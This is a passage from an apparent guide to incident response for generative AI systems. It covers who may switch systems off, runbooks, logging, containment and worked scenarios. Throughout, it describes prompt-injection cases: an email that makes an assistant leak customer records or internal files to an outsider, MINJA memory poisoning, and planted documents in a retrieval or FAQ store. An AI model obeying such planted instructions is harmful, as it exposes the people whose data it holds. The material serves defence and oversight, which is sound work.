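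Qualifications have begun to appear, including ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management. A certificate shows that someone has studied the subject, but an employer will learn more by giving candidates an afternoon to extract a customer record from a copy of the support assistant filled with invented ones. Asking them how to fix the leak reveals even more. Someone who only wants to reword the assistant's instructions has missed the main difficulty, while a stronger candidate will ask why the assistant can email strangers at all.

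## Who should hold which decisions?

A new recruit who asks why the support assistant can email strangers still has to find someone with the authority to change that. Owning an AI system involves at least nine decisions, which a company can assign separately:

- which systems belong in the inventory, and whether it is complete
- whether to approve a proposed use of AI
- whether to accept the risk that remains after the defences are in place
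- which data and tools an agent may use
- whether the system has passed its tests before release
- when to declare an incident
- when to switch the system off, in whole or in part
- what to tell customers, regulators and other outsiders
- when the system may return to service

These decisions have different deadlines and need different knowledge. A committee can take a month to approve a use, but someone has to be able to switch the assistant off within minutes. A lawyer can judge what to tell a regulator but probably can't judge a test for prompt injection. A single "AI owner" for everything will lack the knowledge for some decisions and be unavailable when others are urgent.

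### Who does what in an incident

A RACI table shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person has the final say and answers for the result. Those consulted give advice beforehand, and those informed are only told what is happening.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which its governing board approved that October, includes this example:

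| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
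| Write the report afterwards | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The commander decides whether to take a model offline, and the engineer carries out the decision. The engineer doesn't have to weigh the harm to the business, and the commander takes the blame if the shutdown proves unnecessary, which should make the engineer more willing to act.

CoSAI tells companies to adapt the table, and most would need to. A commander who has to consult a lawyer before taking the model offline may have to leave it running overnight. A company could let the commander act first when it is losing money or data. The engineer's double role in the investigation is also risky, because an engineer who built the system would be looking for their own mistake. Someone from another product might do better.

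The table has no column for the SOC, although SOC analysts will often see the first alert. It also has no row for returning the system to service. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery but does not specify which leader should give it.

### Roles in the OWASP and Japanese guides

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) arranges its example by role instead of by decision, so a data scientist can easily look up their duties but would find it harder to learn who may switch a system off. The incident response team is responsible for containment, with a security lead accountable. The engineers who deploy models are responsible for rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of a model, with an engineering lead accountable. OWASP also describes a model governance lead who decides whether a rollback or kill switch is warranted,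 and an executive sponsor who makes risk decisions. If a company copied all of this into its plan, four people could claim the same decision.

CoSAI's choice of the incident commander is better for emergencies, because a company can always have a commander on duty, while the governance lead may be on holiday. OWASP's example target for a critical incident is to start containing it within 15 minutes, which rules out anyone who isn't on call. The governance lead's knowledge of model versions would still help the commander choose what to do.

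OWASP gives more useful advice on deputies. It recommends that every critical AI system have an owner, and that every contact have a second phone number, a secure way to be reached and a backup person. If each person has an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes at night, one deputy raises the chance that somebody answers to 96%, and a second raises it to just over 99%. The gain is smaller if the same event, such as a company party or a phone network failure, can keep them all from answering.

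In its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends that the CISO and the chief AI officer, an executive whom some companies appoint to direct their use of AI, should lead the preparations for AI incidents. It treats funding those preparations as a decision for top management. The book's five-question check for the chief AI officer covers the risk to the business, the need to monitor and control AI, cooperation with suppliers, resources, and whether the officer has pictured how a response would work. None of the questions covers who declares an incident or stops a system, so the company still has to give those decisions to someone on duty.

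The AI Safety Institute also wants people to be able to stop only part of a system, because a company that can't isolate the faulty part may have to shut everything down. It imagines an AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest part to stop, drawing on a register of predefined measures. This is a vision of the future, and the institute gives no test results for it. If a company built such a judge, someone would have to approve the register in advance and answer for how the judge used it.

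CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (May 2026) gives its own example of graded stops. In it, software gives an agent mild corrections automatically, operations staff redirect or pause it within minutes, the incident commander halts it within 10 seconds after a safety violation, and the CISO or another executive orders an emergency shutdown. The last two grades would be hard to follow because a human commander can't read an alert and decide in 10 seconds, and the most serious stop depends on the people who are hardest to reach. It would be safer to let automatic rules or anyone on duty stop the agent, and to require senior approval only for restarting it.

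These are all experts' recommendations, and nobody appears to have tested them against one another. The case for giving the switch to the commander therefore rests more on argument than on evidence.

### How duties split between developer, host and deployer

The May 2026 framework also covers duties that cross company boundaries. Its main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI illustrates this with a customer chatbot that reveals personal data after a prompt injection:

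- The model's developer is accountable for how easily the model gives in to injection, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud host is accountable for protections such as isolating its customers from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- Whoever built the application is accountable for its guardrails, its input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
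- The deployer is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having incident procedures.

The company with the support assistant both built and deployed it, so the company would be accountable for the last two items. The developer's duties are lighter, which is reasonable as long as developers can't rule out prompt injection, though a sceptic might point out that people from Anthropic, IBM and Cisco have led or presented CoSAI's work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) similarly make the application's provider accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and products.

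How the supplier and customer split accountability depends on what the customer buys. With a finished service such as Microsoft Copilot, the supplier is accountable for the standing instructions, the retrieved documents and the prompts that call tools, while the customer is accountable for what its users type. On a managed platform, the customer writes the standing instructions and shares accountability for retrieved documents with the supplier. A customer that rents bare machines is accountable for nearly all the text that reaches the model.

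The host and the developer may also be different companies. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* warns that a cloud provider generally isn't responsible for security flaws in a model a customer chooses to run on the provider's machines. Oracle rents out such machines, so it has a commercial interest in this position.

CoSAI leaves the question of who pays when an accountable party fails to laws and contracts. Customers will usually seek compensation from the deployer. OWASP describes how Air Canada's chatbot invented a policy on bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the misled passenger.

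### What a deployer has to secure by contract

A deployer that rents a model can't inspect its training, see all of the supplier's logs or prevent the supplier from changing it. The AI Safety Institute illustrates the problem with a fictional call centre. An attacker hides an instruction in the centre's FAQ database, and its AI starts telling callers that all returns are free. So many return requests follow that the warehouse can't function. The model's developer says the model was working normally, and the firm that fine-tuned it finds nothing wrong in its logs. The call centre suspends its AI without learning the cause.

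CoSAI says contracts must define who does what in an incident. For a rented model, the most important terms concern things the deployer can't see or change for itself:

- Logs: the contract should state which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly the deployer can get them during an incident.
- Model changes: the supplier should give notice before it changes the model, and keep the old version available long enough for the deployer to test the new one.
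- An incident contact: the supplier should provide a person or desk that answers at any hour, with an agreed response time, and promise to report its own breaches.
- Stopping and restarting: the deployer needs controls it can operate without the supplier's help. After an incident at the supplier, it also needs written confirmation of the fix before it reconnects.

OWASP offers a partial check on unannounced changes. The deployer regularly sends the model the same test questions and watches for shifts in the answers. A shift may mean the supplier has updated the model or someone has tampered with it, and the deployer would have to ask which.

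CoSAI adds a list of evidence to request, including red team results from the model's developer and documents from an agent's supplier on how to override the agent. A small company will often have to accept standard terms, but it can still compare suppliers on this evidence before buying and give an agent fewer permissions if the evidence is poor.

### A bank's support agent

Suppose a bank runs an AI support agent that reads customers' email and can refund charges of up to £200. Staff deal only with exceptions. The bank trained the model itself and runs it on its own machines. The table gives each decision one owner and one deputy. The last column shows what changes if the bank rents the model from a supplier instead.

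| Decision | Owner | Deputy | Who does the work if the bank built the model | What changes if it rents the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory | AI security lead | Product security manager | The product team reports its models, data and tools | Purchasing staff add the supplier's contacts and model version |
| Approve the use | Chair of the AI committee | Vice-chair | The product manager makes the case | Nothing |
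| Accept the remaining risk | Head of retail banking | Chief operating officer | The AI security lead describes the risk | Nothing |
| Grant access to refunds | Head of payments | Payments operations manager | The identity team sets up the agent's account | Nothing |
| Pass the release tests | AI security lead | Product security manager | The bank's testers attack the model and the whole agent | The supplier tests the model, and the bank still attacks the whole agent |
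| Declare an incident | Incident commander on duty | SOC shift leader | A SOC analyst raises the alarm | The supplier may also raise it |
| Switch off | Incident commander on duty | SOC shift leader | The on-call engineer removes the refund permission, or stops the agent or the model | The engineer can cut the connection to the model, but only the supplier can stop or repair it |
| Tell outsiders | General counsel | Deputy general counsel | Communications and compliance staff write the messages | They need facts from the supplier |
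| Approve the return | CISO | Chief risk officer | The AI security lead reports the new test results | The supplier confirms any fix to the model |

Renting the model changes the work in six of the nine rows but doesn't change any owner or deputy. The bank still has to make every decision in the table, with less information and fewer controls. It no longer controls when to replace the model, a decision that isn't in the table. The head of data science chose this when the bank ran its own model, but now the supplier can retire a version and the bank can only decide whether to accept the new one. If the bank bought the whole agent as a finished service, the supplier would also control its code and standing instructions, and the on-call engineer might have only the switches the supplier provides.

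The bank gives the switch to whoever is on duty because a false alarm costs little. Suppose an attacker could obtain 30 refunds an hour at £200 each. Waiting from 3 a.m. until the managers arrive at 9 would cost £36,000. If the commander removed the refund permission for those six hours, staff might later have to process 120 genuine refunds by hand at £5 each, or £600 in total. Removing the permission is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack exceeds 600/36,000, or 1 in 60. Stopping the whole agent would leave every email unanswered, so the commander would want stronger evidence first.

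### Weak points in the assignments

Suppose the bank made both the commander and the head of retail banking accountable for switching the agent off. If both had to agree, and each had an 80% chance of answering at night, the chance of getting a decision within 15 minutes would be 64%. If either could act alone, it would be 96%, the same as with a deputy, but each might assume that the other was dealing with it. A deputy knows to act when the owner doesn't answer. Requiring two people to approve the agent's return is less harmful, because a delay then causes inconvenience rather than financial loss.

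CoSAI breaks its rule of having one accountable party when agents are highly independent. It grades agents from level 0, where they only provide information, to level 5, where they make decisions across several areas and people review those decisions afterwards. At levels 4 and 5, the supplier of the agent's platform and the application's developer have "shared accountability" for how the agent behaves. The bank's agent is at level 4, because staff handle only exceptions. If the bank used an outside platform, it could still follow the rule by dividing the activity further. The platform's supplier would be accountable for providing a working stop control, and the bank's developers for the limits on refunds.

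An owner may also lack the power to carry out a decision. The commander might order the agent shut down, only to find that the one engineer with access reports to a manager who wants to keep it running. The bank needs a standing order that on-call engineers follow the commander's instruction first and dispute it later. CoSAI recommends testing the kill switch of a level 4 agent every month or after each deployment. These tests would also reveal whether anyone on the night shift has an account on the right console.

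The head of payments could have the same problem in a less visible form. A decision to limit refunds to £200 has little force if the limit appears only in the model's instructions. In a September 2026 guide on this problem, CoSAI argued that authorisation "can't live inside the model". The refund system itself has to reject refunds above the limit.

The product manager's bonus may depend on how much email the agent handles, which would give them a reason to dismiss a run of odd refunds as a glitch. The table therefore gives them no decisions, although the others should ask for their advice. The head of retail banking also wants the agent to succeed, but has a reason to take refund losses seriously because they come out of the division's budget. Much of the harm from leaked customer data, however, falls on customers. The bank could therefore let the head of retail banking accept refund losses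 up to a fixed amount and send any risk to customer data to the chief risk officer.

The CISO may be biased the other way, because people are more likely to blame a CISO for a second incident than for an agent that stays off too long. The bank can limit this bias by agreeing in advance which tests the agent must pass, and by letting the head of retail banking appeal to the chief executive. A small company may have to give several of these decisions to the same person, but it should still avoid letting someone whose pay depends on the agent decide when to switch it back on.

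## What must a runbook for a generative system contain?

The runbook should list which permission to remove, what to copy first and how to check that the change worked. A commander with the authority to stop the support assistant at 3 a.m. still needs someone who knows these steps. A company doesn't have to invent all of them, because the ordinary incident response cycle also applies to generative systems.

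Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out that cycle for NIST as six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect prepare the organisation, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident. The 2012 version had four phases arranged in a circle, which suited a time when responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want responders to share lessons as soon as they learn them. They leave out detailed procedures because these change too often for a fixed document, so each organisation has to write its own.

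For a generative system, the preparatory functions each need an addition:

- **Govern:** The incident policy has to cover harmful output as well as break-ins, and settle how much of its customers' conversations the company may log. Otherwise responders will be arguing about both during an incident.
- **Identify:** The inventory has to list each system's model, standing instructions, data sources and tools, along with whatever relies on its output. OWASP counts decisions that people or programs made using a faulty output as part of the damage. If an agent has wrongly approved refunds, someone has to find them.
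- **Protect:** The company has to save known good versions of the instructions, guardrails and retrieval store, and of the model if it hosts one. Nobody can roll back to a version that no longer exists.

The remaining functions need more changes, mainly because the evidence consists of text and the same input can produce different outputs.

### Recognising an incident

An ordinary security alert might flag an unauthorised program or a login from an unusual country. For AI systems, Microsoft also lists as warning signs unusual outputs, sudden rises in user complaints, odd behaviour after an update, and shifts in the scores from content classifiers (programs that rate text for harmful material). A company that doesn't collect these signals may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

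OWASP suggests rules that the SOC can automate. If requests from one internet address fail more than 50 content checks in 10 minutes, the system suspends the access key and notifies the person on call. If an output looks like a password or access key, the system blocks it and replaces the credential. OWASP also says every alert should link to a runbook that names the person on call and lists the evidence to gather and the checks to make in the first hour.

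Neither rule would have caught the leak in the opening case, which took only one politely worded email. A better alert for that assistant would check its logs to see whether, after opening a customer's record, it sent its next message to an address belonging to that customer. Ordinary code can do this check, and someone should review any message that went elsewhere.

Alerts about wording need more caution. Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigating its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services treats a positive result from the jailbreak detector as a possible attack that needs confirming, according to the news site TechInformed. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour also deserve a check, but a heavy user or an automated process can produce the same pattern.

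Suppose a system receives 100,000 messages a day, including 10 attacks. A detector that catches 9 of the attacks and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages will raise about 109 alerts a day, of which about 100 will be false. If analysts had to shut the system down at each alert, they would be doing so all day. The runbook should instead list what to check next, such as whether the model called a tool after the flagged message.

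### Judging how serious it is

Security teams usually classify incidents by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A leaked record fits this scheme, but a chatbot can attack an ethnic group or explain how to make a weapon without disclosing a secret, altering data or going offline. Microsoft warns that if the classification has no place for such harms, analysts will file them under "other" and lose useful information. The runbook therefore needs categories for dangerous instructions, content that targets a group, and false advice that someone may act on, and it must name a person who can judge each.

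OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of several kinds of impact and uses the highest score as the overall severity. A leak that scores 4 for data, 2 for loss of function and 1 for each of three other kinds is therefore critical, even though its average score is 1.8. For a first judgement, this is safer than averaging because low scores can't offset a serious one.

The score still depends on who receives the output. Microsoft compares inaccurate medical information with inaccurate trivia. The technical fault may be the same, but the harm is very different. An analyst can improve the first score by asking who saw the output, whether they are likely to act on it, and whether anyone can undo the result. The commander should revise the score as evidence arrives, since a leak that seemed to involve one customer may turn out to involve hundreds.

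Microsoft also advises making it safe for staff to escalate early, because a late escalation can do far more harm than an unnecessary one. A runbook can help by telling the analyst to call the commander when in doubt, without first requiring proof of an attack.

### Evidence to save

CoSAI points out that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and instructions, so the company has to save the original output. Together with the rest of the record, it can answer specific questions about the support assistant's leak:

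| What to save | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Full input, including the customer's email | Whether someone planted an instruction |
| Raw output | What the assistant disclosed, and to whom |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions) | Whether the company's own wording contributed |
| Versions of the model and guardrails | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the instruction came from somewhere other than the email |
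| Stored memory | Whether an earlier conversation planted false information |
| Tool calls and their results | Which records the assistant opened and what it did with them |
| Identities of the agent and the user | Whose permissions the assistant used, and who started the task |
| Time and session number | Which entries in different logs belong together |

The session number is easy to overlook. In Amazon's cloud, when an AI application triggers another service, the log lists the application as the source of the request. Without the session number to link that entry to the conversation, investigators may know that the assistant sent an email but not who prompted it.

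AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* gives investigators seven areas to examine (AWS is Amazon's cloud business). For a typical system, the questions are roughly these:

- **Access:** Does the company still control its account, and can an intruder still get in?
- **Infrastructure changes:** Has anyone altered the servers, databases or websites around the system?
- **AI changes:** Has anyone altered the model, application code or guardrails, or switched off the logging?
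- **Data store changes:** Has anyone added, changed or deleted documents, training data or agents?
- **Invocation:** What did people send to the model, and what came back?
- **Private data:** What confidential data could the system reach, and did anyone read or change it?
- **Agency:** What could the system do in other services, and did it do anything it shouldn't have?

AWS describes a hypothetical incident in which an intruder finds a company's credentials in a public code repository and uses them to get into the account. The intruder then removes the guardrails, requests access to more models and uploads false documents to the knowledge base. An investigator who looked only for prompt injection would miss how the intruder got in. The people who manage accounts and servers can answer several of AWS's questions without knowing much about AI, but they would probably need help with the questions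 on invocation and agency.

In the same example, nobody had turned on the log of prompts and responses, so the investigator can't find out what the intruder asked the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, this log is off by default. A company should check that setting before launch, because turning it on after an incident won't recover the missing text.

Microsoft's June 2026 playbook follows a similar sequence. Investigators establish who used the system, when, through which service, and which files or emails it accessed, then check whether any alerts fit the same chain of events. The list of files gives a first estimate of the extent of the damage. However, TechInformed reports that Microsoft's audit logs don't hold the full prompts and responses, so investigators need separate tools to get them. The SOC should find out in advance whether its analysts have the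 licences and permissions to use those tools at night.

The playbook also connects events that might look harmless on their own. If a credential appears in a model's response and someone lists the account's access keys within an hour, the two events may be part of the same attack. The company should replace an exposed credential even if nothing else happens. Agents that people can use without logging in are harder to investigate because the logs may not show who used them.

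### The conflict with privacy

Privacy staff want the company to store as little of its customers' conversations as possible, delete it soon and remove names. Microsoft notes that these limits leave investigators with less evidence, and advises companies to settle the conflict before an incident. The logs can be as sensitive as the customer database, but without them the company may be unable to tell whether the assistant leaked one record or a thousand, and so may have to warn every customer.

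AWS recommends restricting who can read the logs and masking sensitive details, but masking can also remove what investigators need. If the log replaces every email address with "hidden", investigators can't see that the assistant sent 40 customers' records to the same stranger. Giving each address its own code, and using that code every time the address appears, would show the pattern. A privacy officer could hold the key that turns the codes back into addresses.

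A company could also keep different records for different periods. It might keep times, versions, file names and tool calls for a year, but the full text for only 60 days in a separate store that two people must open together. When someone declares an incident, the system should suspend deletion automatically. How long the company keeps the text should depend on how long it takes to discover incidents. If customers typically report problems after three weeks, a company that deletes the text after seven days will usually no longer have it.

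Many responders will want an AI tool to summarise the logs, and Microsoft uses AI to examine outputs in volumes too large for a human team to read. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools. The logs of a prompt injection contain the hostile instruction, and the summarising model will read it. So the tool should run in isolation, without permission to send messages or change records, and a person should check the important passages in the original logs.

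### Containment, from mildest to strongest

Microsoft and CoSAI seem to disagree about the first step. Microsoft wants responders to stop ongoing harm before they investigate, while CoSAI wants them to copy the evidence before they contain anything. A company can usually do both if its logs go automatically to a separate store and a script can copy the rest within seconds. If it has no such script and the assistant is still leaking records, responders should stop the leak first, even though they may lose some evidence.

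The choice of containment also affects how much they lose. These are typical costs:

| Option | What it does | Cost to the service | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks particular text, senders or outputs | Stops some genuine messages, and an attacker can reword | Blocked messages, unless the filter keeps copies |
| Throttle | Limits how many requests the system accepts | Slows genuine users and won't stop an attack that needs one email | Very little |
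| Remove a tool | Prevents one type of action | Staff do that work by hand | The old permission settings |
| Revoke credentials | Cuts off an account or access key | Breaks anything else that uses the same credential | Live sessions that show what an intruder was doing |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier model, prompt or set of documents | Loses later improvements and may restore old flaws | The suspect version, if the rollback overwrites it |
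| Switch off | Stops the whole system | Ends the service and may leave tasks half finished | Anything the system held only in temporary memory |

For the support assistant, removing the permission to send email is a good first choice. It stops the leak, preserves nearly all the evidence, and lets the assistant keep drafting replies for staff to send. A throttle would be almost useless in this case, but it could slow someone who is copying a model by asking it thousands of questions.

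The right option depends on how the attack gets in. CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection calls for suspending the session if the hostile text came from a user, filtering or removing the page if it came from a retrieved web page, and taking the agent offline if someone planted it in the agent's configuration. These responses are sensible, but the playbook's first step is a scan for known attack wording, so a new attack could pass as harmless and end the procedure there. An analyst with other evidence of an attack should be able to start at the second step.

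For a simple chatbot, CoSAI suggests lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the model's word choices vary. This makes the outputs more predictable, but the model can still follow an attacker's instructions.

Restarting a system doesn't remove an attack from its stored memory. CoSAI describes research on an attack called MINJA, in which ordinary-looking questions led agents to save false reasoning and use it later when answering other people. In one test, a medical agent gave the wrong rationale for a patient's treatment. Responders have to copy the memory before they clear the false entries or reset it, because they may otherwise destroy the only record of what the attacker planted.

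Japan's AI Safety Institute wants companies to be able to stop only part of a system. It sorts systems by whether people can see what is happening inside them and whether they can control the parts separately. If personal data got into an assistant's document collection, better logs would identify the file, and a separate control for each source would let someone remove it without stopping the whole assistant. The institute also recommends a control channel with higher privileges that still works when the AI system misbehaves. In practice, the agent's account must not be able to change or disable its stop switch.

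If a supplier hosts the model, the company may be unable to roll it back. If the supplier is compromised, OWASP advises cutting the connection, disabling the code that calls the model and replacing the associated keys. The runbook should also specify what users will see while the connection is down, since an error on a support page will quickly lead to a queue of phone calls.

### Repair in three stages

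Microsoft divides repair into stages because a lasting fix for an AI system may take much longer than customers can wait. In the first hour, responders reduce the active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend the protection to thousands of related items, mostly through automation. After that, they fix the source, which may mean changing a classifier, the model or the system around it.

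For the support assistant, the stages might look like this:

1. Within an hour, the on-call engineer removes the permission to email outside addresses and sets the hostile message aside.
2. Over the next day, the team searches for similar messages and checks every email the assistant has sent since the first one arrived. It also looks for other assistants with the same permissions.
3. In the following weeks, developers change the mail system so that the assistant can write only to the address on the customer's record.

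Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs a losing proposition as a permanent solution because attackers adapt. It prefers better classifiers and changes to the system. The tests by Nasr and colleagues cast doubt on whether better classifiers will keep stopping attacks, so changing the mail system is the more dependable fix.

Responders also have to identify what needs repair. Uploading false documents to a retrieval store changes only what the model reads, although AWS says the documents in its example "corrupted the LLM". Removing them and rebuilding the search index should be enough. If the company had trained a model on them, it would have to return to an earlier version or train again.

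Sometimes responders won't find a single cause. Microsoft warns that a bad output can result from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved material and the user's context, and that responders shouldn't stall while waiting for certainty. A report can list the likely contributing factors and what the company has done about each, and the commander can proceed on that basis.

### Returning to service

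Microsoft recommends monitoring the system after each stage. Each monitoring period needs a defined end, and it is usually better to set this as a number of requests than a number of days. By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 requests without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.1%. An assistant that handles 3,000 emails a day could reach that number in one day, but one that handles 200 a day would need 15 days.

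A quiet watch period may also mean that nobody attacked. Testers should therefore send new versions of the attack throughout. Someone also has to read a sample of the assistant's replies, because a customer who receives another person's data may not report it. If the model or its instructions change during the watch period, the count should start again.

CoSAI recommends restoring the service in phases. The support assistant could first draft replies for staff to approve, then answer simple questions on its own, and only later open customer records. CoSAI also suggests holding a review within one or two weeks of the incident's end. That is soon enough to improve the runbook, but other product teams need to know about the attack within the first day, while they can still check their own systems.

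### Looking after the responders

Some AI incidents require people to read or view large amounts of graphic, violent or exploitative material. Microsoft warns that this has measurable psychological effects that build up over days or weeks, and that exhausted people make worse decisions. It recommends scheduled breaks, structured handovers, coaching and support from colleagues. Some teams also use visual-spatial activities during breaks to reduce the effects. Managers should discuss all this before an incident, and can learn from content moderation teams, who do similar work every day.

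For incidents in which someone has used an image generator to make abusive pictures, the runbook should limit how long one person reviews the material, name a replacement, and let people decline the task without giving a reason. Automated sorting can reduce the number of images anyone has to open. A leak of delivery addresses doesn't call for these measures.

### How the published guides compare

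The CoSAI, OWASP and Japanese guides agree on the main points. They all extend an existing incident response programme, and they recommend keeping better records of what the AI system did and containing parts of the system separately where possible. They define AI incidents to include both attacks and harmful behaviour that no intruder caused.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because all three started from NIST's cycle. CoSAI and the AI Safety Institute still arrange much of their advice by the four older phases, which the institute attributes to the 2025 revision. This does little harm, since Nelson and colleagues map the old phases to the new functions and tell organisations to use whichever model suits them.

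The guides differ more in their practical use. CoSAI's is the most useful for deciding what to log and how to contain different kinds of system, and its sample playbooks are machine-readable. OWASP's has more on severity, time limits, tampered model files and suppliers. The AI Safety Institute's helps with thinking about gaps in logging and control, but it has few steps that someone on call could follow.

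They also differ on shutdown. OWASP says a severe incident needs immediate containment, such as taking the system offline, while the institute says better design should avoid a full shutdown. The institute's approach is less disruptive when responders know which part has failed, but OWASP's is safer when they don't and the system can do serious damage.

OWASP and Microsoft also disagree about deadlines. OWASP's example for a critical incident allows four hours to remove the cause and eight to restore the service, whereas Microsoft sets no limit for fixing the source. Four hours may be enough to delete a poisoned document or remove a permission, but it is unrealistic for retraining and testing a model. If a company applied that limit to every repair, its staff would be tempted to call a filter a permanent fix.

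Very little field evidence supports any of this. CoSAI's five case studies consist of four research papers on attacks and the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which did not involve generative AI. Some of the scenarios CoSAI lists as "Real World Cases" come from experiments. The intruder at Capital One took data on more than 106 million people. The bank had formally adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework and had logs of the intrusion, but it learned of the breach from an outsider. The lesson of the most realistic case in the collection is therefore that a framework and logs achieve little if nobody acts on them.

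Two of the five incidents OWASP describes affected the public. Air Canada's chatbot invented a fare policy, and users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hateful messages in 2016. The other three were weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated. The Japanese scenarios are all hypothetical, as is the case AWS uses to illustrate its method. Microsoft draws on its own response work but gives no figures on how well its stages perform.

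None of the guides compares organisations that followed its advice with others that didn't, but their lists are useful reminders of what people forget under pressure. The time limits are guesses, which a company should replace with times from its own rehearsals. If it takes 25 minutes to reach the on-call engineer and remove a permission, the runbook should list 25 minutes rather than 15.

### A one-page template

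The person on call should be able to use the runbook without reading the policy behind it. A copy should be available outside the company's main systems, in case an intruder has disabled them. The top of the page gives the basic facts:

- **System:** name, product owner, model version and the supplier's incident contact
- **Incident type:** for example, "assistant sends data to the wrong person"
- **Reach:** the data it can read and the actions it can take
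- **Start when:** the alerts or reports that trigger this runbook
- **Treat as critical if:** the people, data or actions that raise the severity
- **Contact:** the commander, the deputies, the main channel and a backup outside the company's systems
- **Last rehearsed:** the date, and how long containment took

The steps follow, with typical entries that each company would replace with its own names and tools:

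| Step | Owner | Tool | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the signal and call the commander | SOC analyst | Alert console | The commander or deputy has answered |
| 2. Declare the incident and set its severity | Incident commander | Incident log | The log shows the time, the level and the reason |
| 3. Suspend deletion and copy the evidence | SOC analyst | Log store and copying script | The copies open and include the full text |
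| 4. Apply the mildest containment that stops the harm (before step 3 if harm continues and copying would delay it) | On-call engineer | Permissions console | A test of the blocked action fails |
| 5. Find the affected people, records and decisions | AI security lead | Logs and business records | The list covers the whole period since the first sign |
| 6. Tell outsiders | General counsel | Approved messages | Each required notice has a time of sending |
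| 7. Look for similar cases and extend the containment | AI security lead | Automated search | Other product teams have checked their systems |
| 8. Fix the source | Product team | Normal release process | The original attack and new versions fail in repeated tests |
| 9. Approve a return in phases | CISO | Release checklist | Ordinary requests work and the limits hold |
| 10. Run the watch period | SOC | Dashboard and sampled outputs | The system reaches the agreed number of requests without a failure |
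| 11. Review the response and update this page | Incident commander | Incident log | Every change has an owner and a date |

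## How would the response to four common incidents run?

The runbook template can guide the response to four kinds of incident: a hostile email, false entries in stored information, dangerous advice with no attacker, and a problem at a supplier. The supplier examples are a malicious software component and a model that changes without notice. All organisations, times and counts are fictional, except in the Air Canada and LiteLLM cases. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* provides the target for each response, which is that responders should be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause.

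### A workplace assistant leaks files

An insurance company gives its 2,000 employees an assistant that searches their email and shared files. An outsider sends many employees a message that looks like a routine request. As in EchoLeak, nobody has to click anything. When the assistant retrieves the message while answering an employee's question, it sometimes sends text from internal files to the outsider's web address.

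| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | SOC analyst | Sees that the assistant contacted an unfamiliar web address after reading an outside email, and calls the commander |
| 09:20 | Incident commander | Declares a critical incident, because the assistant can open claims files |
| 09:25 | SOC analyst | Suspends log deletion and copies the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and network records |
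| 09:35 | On-call engineer | Blocks the assistant's requests to outside addresses, and checks that a harmless test request fails |
| 10:30 | Mail administrator | Saves a copy of the message, then removes it from every mailbox and from the assistant's search index |
| 11:00 to 16:00 | AI security lead | Works out which sessions leaked and what they contained |
| 16:30 | General counsel | Decides whom to notify |
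| Tuesday | SOC and AI security lead | Look for reworded versions of the message and for other assistants with the same access |

The commander could have switched off the whole assistant at 09:35. Blocking outside addresses stops the leak and disrupts employees less, because they mostly use the assistant to search internal files. If the test request had gone through, the commander would have had to shut the assistant down. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends preparing for this choice by making sure someone can cut off a single connection within minutes without redeploying the application. The paper comes from consultants at Deloitte, which sells such advice.

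An ordinary phishing runbook would mislead responders here. Following it, they would look for anyone who clicked on the link and delete the email from the mailboxes. Nobody clicked, so they would count no victims. The email's text might also remain in the assistant's search index after the deletion, and the assistant could find it again.

Counting the affected employees is difficult because the message doesn't work every time. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore advise investigators to reconstruct events from the logs. The AI security lead narrows the count in stages:

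1. The message reached 1,200 employees.
2. The assistant retrieved it in 340 sessions, which belonged to 260 employees.
3. In 31 of those sessions, belonging to 27 employees, the network records show a request to the outsider's address.
4. For another 40 sessions, belonging to 35 other employees, the network records are missing.

The company therefore has 27 employees with a confirmed leak, 35 it can't be sure about and 198 whose records show no leak. About 10% of the 300 sessions with full records leaked. If the other 40 sessions leaked at the same rate, about four of them did, and the chance that none did is below 2%. The company can't tell which ones leaked, so it treats all 40 as leaks.

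Re-running the attack would have been much less informative. With a 10% leak rate, a tester who sent the message to a copy of the assistant ten times would have had about a 35% chance of seeing no leak (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). More tests could have measured the leak rate accurately, but they wouldn't have identified the employees.

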